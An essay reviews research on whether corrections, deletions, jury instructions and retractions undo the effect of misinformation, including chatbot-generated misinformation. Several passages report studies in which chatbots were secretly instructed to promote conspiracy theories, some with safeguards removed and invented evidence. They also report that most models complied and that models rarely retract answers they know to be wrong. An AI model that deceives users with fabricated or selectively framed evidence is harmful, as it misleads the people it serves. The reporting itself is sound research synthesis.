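The wording of a correction affects how long its effect lasts. In two experiments in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, belief in false headlines rose again between an immediate test and a delayed one, whatever kind of correction people had read, but stayed lower than for uncorrected headlines. Corrections that labeled both the false detail and the true one had the most lasting effect. A notice about rice should therefore probably repeat the claim that reheating makes it safe, call it false, and then explain the toxin.

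Some of a correction's apparent fading may come from guessing. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found that people's answers agreed more with the misinformation after a week, even among those who had never read it. The researchers suggest that people who had forgotten the details of the story guessed whatever seemed plausible, which included the false cause. If so, Y_never shown also rises over time, and a before-and-after comparison would count guesses that people would have made anyway as a failure of the correction.

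Priesol, Jalakšová and colleagues saw accuracy decline only slowly in another Slovak experiment, described in *Logika, fakty či odmeny*. Participants judged 24 claims about geopolitics and finance, and some received advice along with worked examples that rebutted or confirmed 12 of them. For those 12 claims, the advice improved accuracy by 9 percentage points if it came after people had judged the claims and by 7 if it came before. Among people who had received advice, overall accuracy was 72% when the two rounds were a week apart and 68% when they were a month apart. But people partly chose when to return, so those who came back after a month may have differed in other ways.

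S is therefore likely to be higher when measured a few minutes after a correction than a month later, though probably not drastically. This matters for the chatbot experiments because most of them stop after a few minutes.

### A disclaimer under an AI-written article

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to write a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In their first experiment, 603 Americans read either this article or a harmless one about a retiring radio host. After a one-minute word puzzle, they rated how much they agreed with statements such as the claim that lower taxes on high earners would benefit all of society.

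The misleading article influenced people's answers whether its byline named a person or ChatGPT. Some readers then saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info," which had no significant effect. The experiment had all three groups needed to calculate S, and S for the disclaimer was not distinguishable from 0.

Like the vaguer removal notices, the disclaimer raises a general doubt without saying what is wrong. A longer passage, shown before the article, explained why AI systems produce biased or false text. It made people trust AI less in general, but they relied on this article about as much as before.

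Correcting the article's content worked better. In the second experiment, debunking the claims reduced their influence, and combining the debunking with the earlier warning eliminated it (S of about 1). People seem to need to be told what was wrong with the text they read, not just reminded that such text can be wrong.

### A chatbot that misled people and a chatbot that corrected it

The most direct evidence on correcting a chatbot comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. To take part, they had to rate their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to argue for or against it. The researchers call arguing for a conspiracy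 theory "bunking".

In Study 1, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. After conversations of around five minutes, belief rose by 13.6 points on average among people whose chatbot argued for the conspiracy, and fell by 12.1 points among those whose chatbot argued against it.

Everyone in the bunking group then went through a two-stage correction. First, they read a statement that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood they had probably seen false claims. Then they had a second conversation, with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the whole earlier transcript, including the secret instructions, and was told to find and rebut each false claim. When participants rated their belief again afterwards, it had fallen by 19.2 points, to below where it started.

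One participant in Study 2 initially gave a belief rating of 49 out of 100 to the theory that the government controls behavior with chemtrails, supposedly chemicals sprayed from aircraft. After a conversation full of invented evidence, the rating rose to 99, and the participant wrote about the need to stand up to people in power. After the correction, the rating fell to 10.

We can calculate S by using participants' starting belief as an estimate of what people who never saw the misleading conversation would believe. This is reasonable because in similar earlier studies, people who talked to the AI about something unrelated hardly changed their minds. For Study 1, S = 19.2 / 13.6, or about 1.4. Study 2 repeated the experiment with the ordinary GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time, whose safeguards did almost nothing to stop it from promoting conspiracies.

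| | Study 1: safeguards removed | Study 2: standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rise after the misleading conversation | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| Fall after the correction | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| Share of harm undone, S | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Final belief compared with the start | –5.8 | –3.2 |
| Change in people who only heard arguments against the theory | –12.1 | –12.9 |

(The researchers estimated some of these figures separately, so the rises and falls don't add up exactly.)

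These values of S are much higher than the 0.1 or so that a bare correction achieved in the warehouse story. But an S above 1 doesn't rule out a lasting effect of the misleading conversation, because the correction also taught people things that counted against the theory, which would have lowered anyone's belief. People who only heard the case against the theory ended about 12 or 13 points below their starting belief, while people who had been misled and then corrected ended 3 to 6 points below theirs. Part of that gap could be a lasting effect of the misleading conversation, though the comparison is loose because the two conversations had different instructions.

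People may also have given the rating they thought the researchers wanted, having just confirmed that the chatbot had probably misled them. Costello and colleagues cite research suggesting that this is not a serious problem in online experiments, but it is hard to rule out completely when the instruction to doubt is so explicit.

### Limiting the chatbot to true statements

In Study 3, with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, even when promoting a conspiracy. Its arguments for conspiracies then raised belief by 4.55 points instead of 11.9. It still argued against conspiracies about as effectively, lowering belief by 11.0 points.

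Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the chatbot did not follow its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations meant to promote a conspiracy, it made no real attempt to do so, and it often presented facts against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But even when the chatbot did argue for the conspiracy, its effect was only 64% of standard GPT-4o's in Study 2.

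The remaining rise is a problem for any service that tries to catch bad answers by checking facts. Under the truth-only instruction, about 6% of the claims supporting a conspiracy were clearly false, compared with 23% in Study 2. The chatbot could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Someone checking such an answer sentence by sentence might find nothing to remove, and a correction would have to explain what the true statements were arranged to imply.

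### Believing a conspiracy and posting about it

Study 4 measured reuse as well as belief. Its 1,272 participants talked about their conspiracy theory with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2, all since superseded. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a mock social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it publicly. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points among people it was supposed to mislead. The other models raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

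The misleading chatbots changed what people were willing to post much less than the debunking chatbots did. After people talked to the misleading chatbots, the share who would post in favor of their conspiracy rose by 8.8 percentage points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant, and it did not rise reliably with Gemini. After conversations with the debunking chatbots, the share who would post in favor of the conspiracy fell by 23.9 points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2.

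Even people whose private belief hadn't moved in the direction the chatbot argued showed this difference. They may have been cautious about repeating something false in public because it could damage their reputation. In the warehouse experiments, people did the reverse and reused the claim about paint and gas more than they said they believed it, but those students were filling in a questionnaire about an invented fire and had no reputation at stake.

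This is encouraging for someone hoping to stop a chatbot's false claim from spreading, although it leaves out private reuse, such as advice to a flatmate. The posts also came before the corrective conversation, so they show what people would share after being misled or after hearing the case against a theory, but not after being misled and then corrected. There is therefore no S for sharing.

### What the correction did that deletion would not

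None of these studies tested deleting a conversation, so an S of 1.4 is not evidence that removing a chatbot's answer works. Participants were told that the AI might have deceived them, had to confirm that they understood this, and then spent time with another chatbot that had full access to what the first one had said. Each of these steps gave them information that removing the answer would not.

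Participants also received each chatbot reply whole, not streamed, so the studies don't cover an answer that disappears while someone is still reading it. The corrections were possible only because the claims were false and a model could generate an explanation of why.

People might not have looked for a correction on their own, either. In Study 1, those who talked to the misleading chatbot rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 among those who talked to the debunking chatbot. They also gave their chatbot higher ratings for being collaborative, and their trust in generative AI went up.

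Costello and colleagues measured the corrected belief in the same session and report no delayed follow-up. Given how corrections fade, S could well be below 1.4 a month later, though how far below is a guess. The fake news study *Debriefing works* is somewhat reassuring. A week later, participants rated the debunked stories 18.9 for truth on average, compared with 22.1 for new fake ones.

Other chatbot studies have followed people for longer, but they corrected beliefs people already held rather than ones a chatbot had just planted. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), participants discussed a financial misconception of their own with a chatbot, and the change in their belief was still detectable 10 days later. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) followed up on people who had discussed theories about the assassination of Charlie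 Kirk. A month after the killing, those who had talked to a debunking chatbot were no less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about a later mass shooting. Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference was barely significant, and it was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

Being corrected repeatedly may not make people better at spotting the next false claim either. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge over a month whether news items were real. Talking to an AI improved their accuracy by 21% while they had its help. On new items they judged alone, they were 15.3% less accurate in week 4 than at the start. The sample is small, but the results do not support the hope that users whose chatbot keeps correcting itself will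 learn to catch the errors it misses.

### Whether the chatbot should correct itself

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) compared a chatbot's corrections of its own mistakes with corrections from other sources. They had 120 people talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false statement, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page.

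Belief in the false statement fell by similar amounts in all three groups, falling 2.8 points on a seven-point scale when Drew made the correction, 3.0 when Dr. Kerry did and 2.6 when the web page did. But people trusted Drew more if it had admitted the error, rating its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in each of the other groups. One participant whose correction came from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up a lie.

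Sen and Lee had no group without a correction and no group that never heard the false statement, so S can't be calculated. Both statements are also common misconceptions that many participants probably believed before they encountered Drew. Still, the study gives a company worried about losing users' trust some reason to think that admitting an error will damage that trust less than letting someone else find it.

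In that experiment the researchers scripted Drew's correction, so it did not test whether a model retracts its own errors without being asked. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes*, collected wrong answers that three small models had given to questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." They kept only answers that the same model contradicted when asked directly, for instance by giving a different birthplace for the politician it had named. Then they inserted the wrong answer as the start of the model's own response and let it continue writing.

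The models rarely retracted their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, retracting 26% of its wrong answers to questions of this kind, and Olmo 2 7B had the lowest, retracting 1.5% when asked to name a celebrity's child. Between 77% and 99% of the models' retractions were of answers that were wrong.

These models had the necessary information, since they could produce it when asked. Yang and Jia traced the failure to a pattern in a model's internal activity that indicates whether it is treating an answer as correct, which they call its belief. When the models wrote a wrong answer, they often showed the pattern that goes with a correct one. When the researchers pushed the pattern the other way, the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, right and wrong alike. This was partly because they kept writing. Llama usually stopped right after the name, but with the pattern altered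 it added details such as a birthplace, which gave it a chance to detect the conflict. Training the models on examples of good retractions also helped.

These models were far weaker than the ones behind today's leading chatbots, so the 26% rate may not apply to current models. Yang and Jia also excluded reasoning models, which write out their working before answering and, they note, often retract things along the way. If a service hides that working, the model can abandon a wrong answer before the user reads it.

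## What happens when text is removed without a correction

A service that deletes an answer without comment gives the reader no reason to think the answer was false. For the deletion to undo any harm, the reader would have to forget the text or decide not to use it. Psychologists have tested both possibilities by asking people to forget things they just studied and by asking mock jurors to ignore evidence they just heard.

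### Forgetting on request

In a directed-forgetting experiment, researchers tell people to forget something and then test them on it anyway. *Drinking the waters of Lethe* (Hackländer, Schlüter and Abel, 2023) used the item method, in which the instruction follows each word. The researchers showed 90 German students 40 words for two seconds each. After each word, some students were told to remember or forget it, while others chose for themselves. After a minute of arithmetic, the researchers asked the students to recall all the words. The students recalled 51% of the words they were meant to remember and 10% of those they were meant to forget, with little difference between those who had chosen for themselves and those who hadn't.

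Much of this gap is probably a failure to learn the "forget" words in the first place. The usual explanation is that people hold a word in mind until the instruction arrives and stop rehearsing it if the instruction is "forget". They know an instruction is coming, whereas a chatbot user doesn't read each sentence expecting to have to discard it, and may have understood and used it before it disappears. The comparison also overstates the effect of the instruction, because it compares the "forget" words with words that people were actively trying to learn.

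Many of the "forget" words were still in memory. In a second experiment, 30 students recalled 46% of the "remember" words and 11% of the "forget" words. They then saw the old words mixed with new ones. Where the researchers had assigned the instructions, students recognized 81% of the "remember" words and 64% of the "forget" words, and wrongly said they had seen 37% of the new ones. With the new words as the never-shown group, S is (81 − 64) / (81 − 37) = 0.39 for recognition. For recall it is about 0.76, assuming that nobody recalls a word they never saw. So someone might be unable to recall a deleted claim unprompted but still find it familiar on seeing it again.

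The list method is closer to withdrawing a whole answer. In *List-method directed forgetting* (Abel, Kuchler and colleagues, 2021), 400 students studied a list of 16 words. For half of them, the researchers faked a software crash, said the computer had opened the wrong file, and asked them to forget the list. Some students in each half then studied a second list, and the rest counted backwards.

The request to forget lowered recall only when a second list followed. One explanation is that people suppress the old words when those words interfere with learning new ones. In a separate experiment with 312 students, the request did not affect how well they recognized the words after 30 seconds, 20 minutes or a day.

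*Can People Intentionally and Selectively Forget Prose Material?* (Pastötter and Haciahmet, 2022) tested memory for prose, which is closer to what people usually ask a chatbot for than a list of unrelated nouns. The researchers gave 126 people three passages on American history, each just under 300 words, with five minutes to study each one. After each passage, they told people to remember it or forget it. The instruction had no significant effect on what people could recall.

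| Material | Recall if told to remember | Recall if told to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, with an instruction after each | 51% | 10% |
| List of words, followed by a second list | 44.5% | 31.5% |
| List of words, followed by counting | 54.6% | 57.3% |
| Second of three prose passages | 28.3% | 26.5% |

(The first row includes students who chose for themselves which words to forget.)

The parts of a passage are connected, so remembering one part often brings back the rest. This may be why the instruction has little effect on memory for prose. But the experiment was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, and people saw each passage's title during the test, which may have helped them recall passages they would otherwise have forgotten. The result is the best available evidence on deleted prose and suggests an S near 0, but the experiment needs to be repeated.

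Labeling text as false doesn't reliably make people forget it either. *Processing of veracity cues* reports that when a label marks part of a coherent story as false, people directly forget only a small proportion of that part. They often forget the label and so assume the text was true. The researchers suggest that crossing out or graying out false sentences might work better. A service that did this would keep the text visible instead of deleting it.

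An answer that someone wanted is probably even harder to forget. The students had no use for the nouns after the test, but a person with leftover rice needed the answer to decide whether to eat it. *Unexpected Events Resist Directed Forgetting* (Kafkas, Mukhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people often retain information they see as critical to a task even when they try to forget it. In the paper's own experiment, 78 people looked at pictures in colored frames, some of which broke a pattern they had learned. Telling them to forget weakened detailed memories of the surprising pictures much less than memories of the expected ones. By analogy, a surprising claim in a chatbot's answer might be harder to forget than an expected one.

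### What people keep after one reading

Readers forget the exact wording of a text quickly and its main points more slowly. Kuhbandner (2020), in *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, had 41 students read 32 pages of a book, telling them only that they would judge how well it taught its subject. In a surprise test, the students saw two versions of each page, the original and one with a synonym in place of a single unimportant word, and had to pick the one they had read.

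Guessing gets half the answers right, so Kuhbandner doubled the percentage of correct answers and subtracted 100. By this measure, the students remembered 20.9% of the words immediately and 7.3% a week later. The later score is still slightly better than chance, although by then the students said they were guessing 94% of the time. A reader may therefore keep traces of the wording without being able to quote it.

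Sacripante, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*, played people two very short stories. In one, a father and son ride a bicycle downhill, the brakes fail and they hit a tree. The researchers scored recall of 12 main events across the two stories and 12 minor details, such as the boy sitting on the handlebars. In one experiment, 87 people retold the stories immediately and again a month later. Their average score fell from 9.90 to 5.63 for main events and from 6.98 to 1.63 for details, so they kept 57% of the gist they had first recalled but only 23% of the details.

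Retelling a story helps people remember it. In another of the experiments, people also retold the stories after three days, and a month after hearing them they still recalled, on average, 8.12 main events and 3.08 details. A user who has explained the reheating trick to a flatmate has had similar practice.

People heard these stories only once, so the percentages may not carry over to a chatbot's answer. But deletion affects gist and detail differently. "Reheating makes old rice safe" is all gist, so deleting the sentence does little to remove it from the reader's memory. A drug dose is a detail, which the reader is more likely to forget or misremember if they can't look at the answer again.

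### Telling jurors to disregard evidence

A reader who remembers a deleted answer could still choose not to use it. Jurors face a similar choice when a judge tells them to disregard inadmissible evidence that a witness has mentioned. That evidence may well be true, such as a real confession that the police obtained illegally. Jury research can therefore show whether withdrawn information still affects decisions when nobody has said it is false.

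In these experiments, mock jurors read or watch a trial and give a verdict. The most useful experiments have the three groups needed to calculate S: jurors who never encounter the disputed evidence, jurors who encounter it and may use it, and jurors who encounter it and then hear the judge tell them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and the judge's instruction did not effectively eliminate its influence.

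The judge's reason for excluding evidence affected whether jurors disregarded it, according to the meta-analysis's conclusions as quoted in *Criminological Highlights*, a digest of criminology research (Doob, Finlay and colleagues, 2007). Jurors were particularly likely to go on using the evidence when the judge gave no reason, cited an unexplained technicality, or excluded it because it had been obtained illegally. They complied more when the judge described it as unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant to the case. Steblay and colleagues concluded that jurors "resist giving up evidence that they believe is probative", meaning evidence that helps to prove something.

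Gizmodo describes a mock murder trial in which participants read a transcript and the judge ruled wiretap evidence inadmissible. In a 1997 study of this kind, jurors disregarded evidence when the judge excluded it for lack of credibility, but not when the judge excluded it on a legal technicality.

Jurors seem to care more about whether evidence is reliable than about whether they are allowed to use it. A juror may remember an instruction to disregard a real confession and still think that a fair verdict should take account of it. A notice that a chatbot's answer "violated our content policy" resembles a ruling that excludes evidence on a technicality, because readers can accept that the company has the rule and still believe the answer.

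*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) tested four additions meant to make the instruction work better: making jurors suspicious of the evidence, giving them a substantive reason to disregard it, having them commit to disregarding it, and having them write advice for future jurors. In a randomized trial of every combination, the additions worked best together. A second trial compared the full set with the standard instruction, with no instruction, and with a group that was never given the evidence. Jurors who got the full set convicted significantly less often than those in the comparison conditions. If that includes the group that was never given the evidence, S was above 1, and the additions made jurors more lenient than they would have been without the evidence. Other mock jurors have also tried so hard to be fair that they leaned towards the defendant.

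The added steps prompted people to do something with the withdrawn information, as did the correction in the chatbot experiments on conspiracy theories. Removing an answer without a correction leaves the user with nothing to respond to.

In two experiments by Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was neutral, but when it was unusual, they leaned more towards conviction than jurors in the control condition. This fits the finding that people struggle to forget surprising pictures when told to. The result for neutral evidence suggests that some deleted text has little influence on later decisions even without a correction.

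Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison because of their verdict. Real jurors might try harder to follow the judge's instructions, or might care more about convicting someone they think is guilty. The experiments show that people can keep using withdrawn information they still believe, but can't show how often chatbot users would.

### Whether deletion draws attention to the text

Deleting text might make matters worse. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025), a legal review, cites earlier research that found that instructions to disregard evidence are "relatively ineffective" at best and at worst cause jurors to pay more attention to that evidence. One possible cause is reactance, or resistance to losing a freedom, which can make a forbidden thing more attractive. In a 1973 experiment by Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold, students wanted to hear a speech more when they learned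 it had been censored.

Something similar can happen outside the laboratory. China's sudden block of Instagram in 2014 led millions of users to get software that evades censorship, according to a 2018 study by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts. Many then joined sites such as Twitter and Facebook, which China had long blocked, and some began reading political pages they had shown no interest in before.

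But people don't always want what a censor has hidden. In a study published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead the students to look for politically sensitive information, though temporary encouragement to read it had a lasting effect. Many of the students had never read the blocked news and did not miss it, unlike the Instagram users, who had lost something they used every day.

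A chatbot user has asked for the answer and started reading it, so they are more like the Instagram users. But someone who has finished reading has less to be curious about than someone who was denied access to a speech. Curiosity is more likely to matter when the text disappears halfway through, as in the Copilot case, because the user can ask again or look elsewhere for the rest.

People also draw conclusions from the deletion itself. In *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy Experiences, Expectations, and Measures*, Minaei, Mondal and Kate (2020) surveyed 191 social media users in the US and Europe. Of these, 51% agreed that deleting a post indicates that its content is sensitive, damaging or embarrassing to the person who deleted it, while 25% disagreed and 24% neither agreed nor disagreed.

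Their own reasons for deleting posts were mostly more mundane. Of the 156 who had deleted something, 64% had done so because a post was out of date and 49% to fix spelling, grammar or facts. Only 6% mentioned embarrassing content. People may therefore read too much into a deletion, including one caused by a software fault.

The survey was about people removing their own posts, so it doesn't show what users think when a company removes a chatbot's answer. But if users also conclude that the removed answer was sensitive or damaging, which doesn't mean it was false, some may take the deletion for censorship and believe the answer more. That could push S below 0.

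Some people look for deleted material. Minaei and colleagues describe Politwoops, a service that collects deleted tweets, and a French Twitter account that republishes deleted posts by public figures and ordinary users. A private chatbot conversation has only one reader, but that reader can still take a screenshot before the text is removed.

### What a removal message should say

If the answer was false, the message should correct it in full. For the rice, it could read: "We removed an answer that said reheating makes rice safe after a night on the counter. That is false. Reheating does not destroy the toxin, so throw the rice out." If the message has to mention company policy, it can do so after that.

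If the service knows only that a classifier flagged the answer, it can't honestly write this message. It can instead say that it hasn't checked the answer's accuracy and that the reader should confirm the answer elsewhere before acting on it. This is weaker than a correction, but it keeps the reader from taking the removal as a judgment on accuracy.

Explaining why text was removed may be unwise when it contained accurate, usable information about something hazardous. Naming the dangerous step would show readers which part mattered, and explaining the danger would confirm that the step works. The jury research suggests that readers would be more willing to disregard the text if the service called it unreliable, but that would be a lie, and readers who discovered it would have less reason to believe the service's real corrections. A short notice that the service doesn't help with the subject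 reveals less, but it also gives readers little reason to disbelieve what they read.

If a service explains its errors in detail but posts only a vague notice when an answer was dangerous, regular users could work out that a vague notice means the answer was right. The service can make this harder by using the vague notice for some harmless or false answers too, but then some people who were misled won't find out what was wrong.

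## How often withdrawn research goes on being used

Scientific journals also withdraw text that people have already read, but they usually leave it available and publish a reason. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, the earliest case Hsiao and Schneider (2022) found in PubMed, the main US index of biomedical papers, was a 1959 paper that its journal retracted in 1966. Because researchers cite their sources, anyone can count how often they use a paper after its retraction. These counts measure reuse in ordinary work, whereas the warehouse fires and mock trials were exercises.

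### How the notice reaches readers

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice and marks the original, often with a "retracted" watermark across its pages. Of the 108 retracted studies in *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research*, 93.5% carried such a watermark. A journal that has doubts but hasn't finished investigating can attach an expression of concern instead, and in both cases anyone can still read the paper.

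The notice also has to reach people who never go back to the journal's website. They may use a PDF they saved years ago, which won't change, or a database or reference manager, which has to get the retraction from the publisher. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* looked into 47 papers that one journal retracted in 2025. The journal had clearly marked its web pages and PDFs, but when the commenter downloaded all 47 references at once from Web of Science, a citation database, the retraction appeared only in a field for article type, and the reference manager EndNote raised no alert.

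Some people keep using a paper long after its journal has promptly issued a specific notice about it. In May 2024 *BMJ Public Health* published a study of deaths during the pandemic, and The Telegraph reported that vaccines "may have helped fuel rise in excess deaths". About a month later the journal attached an expression of concern, noting that the study did not establish any such link. According to Retraction Watch's *BMJ Group retracts paper on COVID-19 vaccines and mortality* (2026), a witness at a recent US Senate subcommittee hearing still used the paper to link vaccines to deaths. The journal retracted the paper in 2026, more than two years after publication.

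### Citations after a notice

Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland tested whether journal notices such as retractions reduce citations. They used 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher, Zatollah Asemi. In 2019 they had reported all of them to the journals, alleging unethical conduct, irregular data and other problems. The journals retracted 23, attached expressions of concern to 38, put some other notice on 41 and left 70 unmarked.

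In a 2026 preprint, researchers found that citations of papers with and without notices followed much the same pattern, rising steadily, peaking 45 to 65 months after publication and then declining. They found little evidence that any kind of notice, including retraction, meaningfully affected citations.

In these results, S, the share of harm undone, was close to 0. Nobody can cite a paper that never appeared, so Y_never shown is zero, and S is the fraction of later citations that the retraction notice prevents.

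Jodi Schneider, who studies retractions at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told Retraction Watch that she was not convinced the result would generalize beyond one author. Studd and colleagues think it does, because the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. The comparison may also understate how well the notices worked. The unmarked papers had the same author and had drawn the same allegations, so a researcher who heard about the affair might have stopped citing all 172.

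The notices also came late, on average five years after publication. By then the papers' citations were near their peak and due to fall anyway. This is a reason to be careful with studies that only compare citations before and after a retraction, such as one cited by Hsiao and Schneider in which 240 of 250 papers had fewer citations afterwards.

Hsiao and Schneider examined how biomedical articles cite retracted papers. They collected 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, that cited a paper after the calendar year of its retraction. They searched in and around each passage for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn", checked whether the article also cited the retraction notice, and read the matches to remove false ones (such as "withdrawal symptoms"). Only 722 passages, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction.

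The other 94.6% didn't necessarily rely on the paper's findings, since some authors cite a paper in passing, as one of several on a subject. But in Schneider's analysis of a retracted respiratory medicine paper, described in Lab Manager, more than 41% of the later citations that didn't mention the retraction discussed the paper in detail. According to *Beyond retractions*, a commentary from the BMJ Group, at least half of the citations that follow a retraction still accept the original claims.

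Citations mention a retraction much more often when it is well known. Hsiao and Schneider list earlier counts for individual papers, including Andrew Wakefield's study linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* retracted in part in 2004 and in full in 2010. From 2005 to 2010, 38% of citations to the study mentioned the retraction, and from 2011 to 2018, 72% did. For two retracted COVID-19 papers, the figure was 47.5%. The 5.4% is therefore probably low more because researchers hadn't heard of the retractions than because they chose to ignore them.

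### From a retracted trial to medical advice

A citation of a retracted trial can harm patients only if it affects their care. Doctors mostly follow guidelines, and guideline writers rely on systematic reviews, which gather the trials on a question and often include a meta-analysis. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced retracted trials through systematic reviews and into guidelines in the VITALITY project, reported in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*.

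They started with 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of them. About a quarter of the trials had got into a review. The researchers then reproduced 3,902 of the meta-analyses and ran each one again without the retracted trials:

| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect (for example, from benefit to harm) | 8.4% |
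| Whether the effect was statistically significant | 16.0% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

In about four fifths of the meta-analyses, neither the direction nor the statistical significance of the result changed when the retracted trials were removed. A retracted trial is often one of many, and its result may agree with the others. Results were more likely to change in meta-analyses of only a few trials.

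The team counted 218 meta-analyses, in 68 reviews, whose conclusions changed substantially. They then found 157 guideline documents that drew on those reviews, most of them from national or international medical bodies.

Not all of the 157 documents gave bad advice. One of the 68 reviews compared drugs for nausea after surgery. In its 19 trials comparing droperidol with granisetron, patients who received droperidol had a 36% higher risk of nausea. Journals have since retracted 16 of those trials, and the remaining three showed no clear difference. A 2014 guideline didn't use this result, but it cited the review to support a statement that the safety of anti-nausea drugs is well established. The review had pooled eight trials on dizziness, a side effect of droperidol, and journals have retracted all eight.

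Xu and colleagues didn't study how hospitals used the guidelines, so we can't tell from their work how many patients received a worse treatment. Their study does show how withdrawn text can affect a doctor's actions even if the doctor has never seen the text.

### Use before the retraction and use after it

Only some of this is due to people ignoring retractions. Half of the trials were retracted more than 21 months after publication, and a review written before a trial was retracted could not have taken the retraction into account. Of the 847 reviews, 523 came out before any of their trials had been retracted. The other 324 (38.3%) came out after at least one retraction, though some were probably almost finished by then.

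Hsiao and Schneider's data have a similar pattern. Of 48,134 passages that cited a retracted paper, 59% appeared before the year of the retraction, 28% after it, and the rest during it.

A retraction notice could prevent later uses of the research if authors checked their references before publishing. Where the research was used before the notice, someone has to correct the finished work. Xu and colleagues report that most of the affected reviews had not published a correction.

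### Telling people directly

In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested whether researchers who had cited retracted trials would correct their work if told about the retractions. They started with 27 retracted trials on osteoporosis and neurology and found 88 reviews and guidelines that cited them as evidence without mentioning the retractions. They judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 45 of these, in most cases substantially.

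Two of the 88 publications had published corrections before the alerts began. In the autumn of 2020, the researchers sent emails about the other 86, giving details of the retracted trials, and emailed again if nobody replied. They randomly assigned whether to email one author or up to three, and whether to include the journal's editor. Writing to three authors raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, while including the editor made no significant difference. The researchers received replies about 44 of the 86. A year later, only nine publications had been corrected.

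Every group in the trial received an email, so we can't tell how many of the nine corrections the emails caused. According to The Publication Plan (2023), 80% of the authors who replied said they were unsure how to proceed. Redoing a review is a lot of work, and the people who wrote it may have moved on. Knowing about a retraction was therefore often not enough to get the review corrected.

A much larger trial tested whether alerts reduce new citations. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, randomly divided 15,921 retracted papers into two groups. In early 2024, a system called RetractoBot sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited them about papers in one group, and sent none about the other. The emails did not significantly reduce citations over the following year.

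Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions in their email. This supports the idea that ignorance is a large part of the problem, which makes it more surprising that telling people had no visible effect. One reason may be that the emails went to people who had already cited the paper, while new citations can also come from people who never had. Those who had already cited it may also have had no plans to do so again. The trial is strong evidence that this kind of alert doesn't reduce citations of retracted papers overall, but weaker evidence about how it affects the people who read it.

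Checking the finished reviews may work better than emailing their authors. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* appears alongside news of a system that routinely checks Cochrane reviews, a widely respected series of systematic reviews, for retracted papers and has found scores of them.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia should be easier to correct than a medical review, because anyone can edit an article in a few minutes. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*. Editors had added 51.5% of the citations before the retraction and 20.1% after it with no warning in the text. The remaining 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start.

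The researchers counted a citation as corrected if editors removed it or added a warning in the main text. A warning in the list of references didn't count, because many readers never look there. The median time to correction was 3.68 years, measured from when the paper was both retracted and cited on the page, so it doesn't include the time the journal took to act. When the researchers collected the data in October 2024, editors still hadn't corrected a third of the citations that needed it.

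The median time to correct a citation was 228 days in the physical sciences but 1,846 days, about five years, in the health sciences. Editors corrected citations faster after a program called RetractionBot had flagged them. They took longer when other researchers had cited the paper heavily, perhaps because they hesitated to challenge a well-known source.

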